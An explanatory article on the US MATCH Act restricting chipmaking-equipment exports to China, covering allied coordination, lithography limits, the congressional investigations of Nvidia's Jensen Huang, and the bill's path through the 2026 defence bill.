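MATCH stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced it in the Senate six days later.

The sponsors want American and allied rules to match. In a statement published by Senate Democrats, Ricketts said American restrictions on chipmaking equipment were stronger than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last". A Chinese factory that cannot buy a machine from a Californian company may be able to buy a similar one from a Dutch or Japanese competitor.

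They also want to stop Chinese companies from buying machines for an older factory and later moving them to an advanced one. Existing controls focus mainly on individual factories, while the bill would also cover the companies that own them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. The bill names Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original bill would also have banned exports of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, to anywhere in China.

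The bill as introduced would have worked like this:

1. American officials would ask allies to adopt controls with the same practical effect as a ban covering the whole of China. Allies would also have to refuse licences for supplying or servicing equipment at certain Chinese facilities.
2. Within 90 days, the officials would brief Congress on the negotiations.
3. If the allies could not show progress within 150 days, the Commerce Department would impose the controls by itself.

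The last step relies on the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American jurisdiction to foreign goods made with American technology, software or components. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for lithography machines, makes light sources for them in San Diego, so it could not easily avoid the rule. If Trump signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the allies would have until 19 May 2027.

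Negotiators softened the bill before adding it to the defence text. The earlier version would have forbidden companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the new one would let them do so with American permission, Faisal reports. Former official Chris McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the text would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. How strict the servicing rule is will depend on how officials judge applications for permission.

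### Why restrict the machines as well as the chips?

Refusing to sell chips to China sends customers to Huawei, which can serve them only if Chinese factories make enough chips. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) describes the bill's targets as "chokepoint" technology that adversaries cannot build themselves. Lithography is the clearest example. The smallest detail that a machine can print in one pass is roughly

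**smallest detail = k × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture**

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The value of k depends on the printing process and is about 0.3 in practice. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, so they can print details of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which China cannot buy, use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With an aperture of 0.33, they can print details of about 12 nanometres.

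A factory without EUV can still make advanced chips by printing one layer in several passes on a DUV machine, with each pass filling gaps left by the one before. If a layer needs four passes instead of one, it takes about four times as much machine time, and small errors in alignment ruin more chips. China therefore needs many DUV machines, and must keep them running, to make advanced chips in large numbers. A ban on spare parts and visits by ASML's engineers would affect the machines already in Chinese factories, which a ban on new sales would not.

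Rhodium Group's estimates for 2030 show why supporters want both kinds of control. Strict chip controls or slow growth in Chinese chipmaking would each raise the American advantage in compute from threefold to fivefold, but both together would raise it to 17-fold. If Washington cuts off only one source of chips, Chinese companies can still use the other.

These estimates do not show that the MATCH Act would cause slow growth. Chinese companies already own many foreign machines and could order more during the 150 days, much as they stockpiled memory before the 2024 ban. Chinese toolmakers would also gain customers, an objection Jensen Huang also makes to chip controls. But lithography machines seem harder to replace than AI chips, and Huawei already sells a usable AI chip.

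Allies would bear the main cost. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, according to Faisal. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that the original bill would put up to $9 billion of sales at risk. The softer servicing rule should reduce that figure. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that in November the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners.

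The Dutch have a reasonable complaint, because a foreign legislature would be deciding what a Dutch company may sell. The threat might still work, since ASML depends on American parts. But the United States also needs Dutch officials to enforce controls and share information, and they may help less willingly if Washington has forced them to agree.

### What did the committees investigate?

The investigations began after Jensen Huang admitted in November to an affair. The woman was reportedly Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Jensen Huang says he does not believe she is one. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

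The Republican chairmen of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the House Intelligence Committee and the House select committee on China asked Huang to answer questions in private. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, said the chairmen would subpoena Huang if he did not agree to a date. Members of the Foreign Affairs and China committees questioned Huang on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. Both interviews were on the record, so the committees can compare the answers with documents and later testimony. The Intelligence Committee was due to question Huang in private on 10 December.

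On 19 November, Mast published the licence records under ECRA's disclosure exception. The records were relevant to the chip bills because they showed who the approved buyers were, and their publication shifted attention from Nvidia to the officials who had approved the sales.

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, supported an investigation into Huang's possible influence on chip policy. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, called Huang to a public hearing on 3 December, which lasted three hours according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Scott told Nvidia to preserve all potentially relevant documents. In the transcript published by Hendrix, Scott names smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access as the committee's main concerns, and says that members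 of both parties had been raising them for months.

Elizabeth Warren told the hearing she wanted to know how Huang had put profits ahead of national security and "why our government let him do that". She said his personal life was not the main question. Some senators called for subpoenas to compel Nvidia's directors and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify or hand over documents.

Scott had asked Lutnick to testify on 10 December, but the committee later moved the date to 17 December. Paktechstan, the website that published Faisal's article, reported that senators had voted to subpoena him if he did not appear. Lutnick was already under pressure because, as Reuters reported, the administration had refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist.

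### Why did Tim Scott's consent matter?

As chairman of the Banking Committee, Scott could have kept the three bills out of the defence text by objecting. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Faisal. He gave it on 3 December.

The Business Times reported that criticism of Huang had led lawmakers to back the package, and that support for stricter controls grew after he testified. But Scott approved the bills shortly before the hearing began, so Huang's testimony could not have changed his mind, though the previous month's reports might have. Scott may also have been waiting for negotiators to soften the MATCH Act or settle other details. Neither he nor the reporters who covered his decision explained the timing.

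Even after Scott agreed, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on the morning of 8 December that the MATCH Act might have to wait until the next year. The armed services committees released the text containing the act later that day.

### How much did the scandal change?

By the time the scandal broke, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved all three bills by large margins, and senior senators had agreed to put them in the Senate's defence bill. In June, The New York Times reported that the Chinese military had been "openly seeking" Nvidia's chips since 2019, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. In September, Warren, Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's leading Democrat, held a news conference before Trump met Xi. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump,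 Xi meet* (2026) describes Democrats pressing the president over chip controls at the time.

The GAIN AI Act, though, had also had support from both parties before negotiators dropped it.

| | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Three chip bills, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by a House committee | No | Yes, all three |
| Passed by the Senate before final negotiations | Yes, in its defence bill | No |
| White House position | Lobbied against it | No public position by mid-July |
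| Included in the negotiated text | No | Yes |

The committee votes gave the 2026 bills an early advantage because negotiators could point to texts that House members had debated and amended. The chairman of the responsible House committee had written one of the bills. The White House, whose opposition was probably decisive in 2025, had not publicly opposed the bills by July. It might have done so during the final negotiations if the scandal had not made that awkward.

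House leaders also showed their support more openly after the scandal. White House officials had phoned Scalise in 2025 to turn him against the GAIN AI Act. On 12 November 2026, the day Huang resigned, Johnson said he favoured limiting China's access to advanced chips and spoke of a "developing consensus in Congress". Republicans who might otherwise have kept the measures out now risked appearing to protect Nvidia during an investigation.

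The MATCH Act is harder to explain this way, because Nvidia does not make lithography machines and the accusations about Megaspeed concern finished chips. Its inclusion suggests general support for stricter controls, although the bill may have benefited from being grouped with two others that dealt directly with the scandal.

The November elections may also have helped the controls get into the bill. Control of Congress will change hands in January, and Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the Banking Committee, has referred to "Chairman Elizabeth Warren". Opponents who expected her to push for stricter bills in 2027 had a reason to settle in 2026 for a softer MATCH Act and an 18-month ban on Blackwell sales.

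The Chip Security Act, which no member of the House committee voted against, would probably have had a good chance even without the scandal. The ban on Blackwell sales would have been at greater risk, because it limits a power Trump has used in negotiations with China and because the White House had fought a weaker measure the year before. The scandal probably turned success from a real possibility into the most likely outcome, but nobody outside the negotiations can say how close the bills came to failing.

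### Who supported and opposed the bills?

Warren summed up the package as "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips". This exaggerates the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would still let BIS license some chips for China. She added that exported chips should carry a tag showing where they go.

In July, the news article that Banks's office reposted described "significant opposition in the tech industry to all three bills", although companies' lobbying differed from bill to bill. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress should leave the controls out of the bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry.

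A defence bill is an awkward place for such detailed trade rules. The December text runs to more than 4,000 pages and also covers water projects, forests and a ban on Chinese cars. House members could vote on it within days of its release, and a member who likes the chip tracking but dislikes the equipment controls has to vote on both together. The objection is weaker because the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already examined versions of all three bills in public, but negotiators made the later changes in private.

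By December, Nvidia's position had become unclear. At the hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill, and asked Huang why he now said he supported it. Huang replied that he did not recall the comment.

During the hearing, Trump wrote on social media that the inquiry should be "strong, tough, and concise" and that Huang should be free to carry on if it found nothing important. He did not mention the bills. The administration had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips in November, so it may have found parts of the package easier to accept than it would have a year earlier.

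China objected as soon as reporters learned of the Senate package in July. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said Beijing rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the bill and warned of damage to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### What did negotiators leave out?

In November, Reuters reported that lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip bills. One was the Remote Access Security Act. Negotiators seem to have left it out as a separate measure but kept a similar requirement. Press accounts of the text do not mention the GAIN AI Act's right of first refusal for American buyers or the SAFE Chips Act's 30-month ban on H200 sales. The text therefore seems to let BIS keep licensing H200s for China, with more supervision from Congress.

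### Where the bill stood on 9 December 2026

The last full-chamber vote on any version of the bill was the House's 216–212 vote on 22 July. Neither chamber had voted on the negotiated text, but the House was due to take it up that week, and The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

Talking Points Memo suggested in November that stricter controls might win enough votes to override a veto. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021, two days before its term ended. Time could be short again, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill reaches Trump on or after 23 December, his ten days to act on it (not counting Sundays) will run past that date. He could then kill the bill by leaving it unsigned, and this Congress could not override him.
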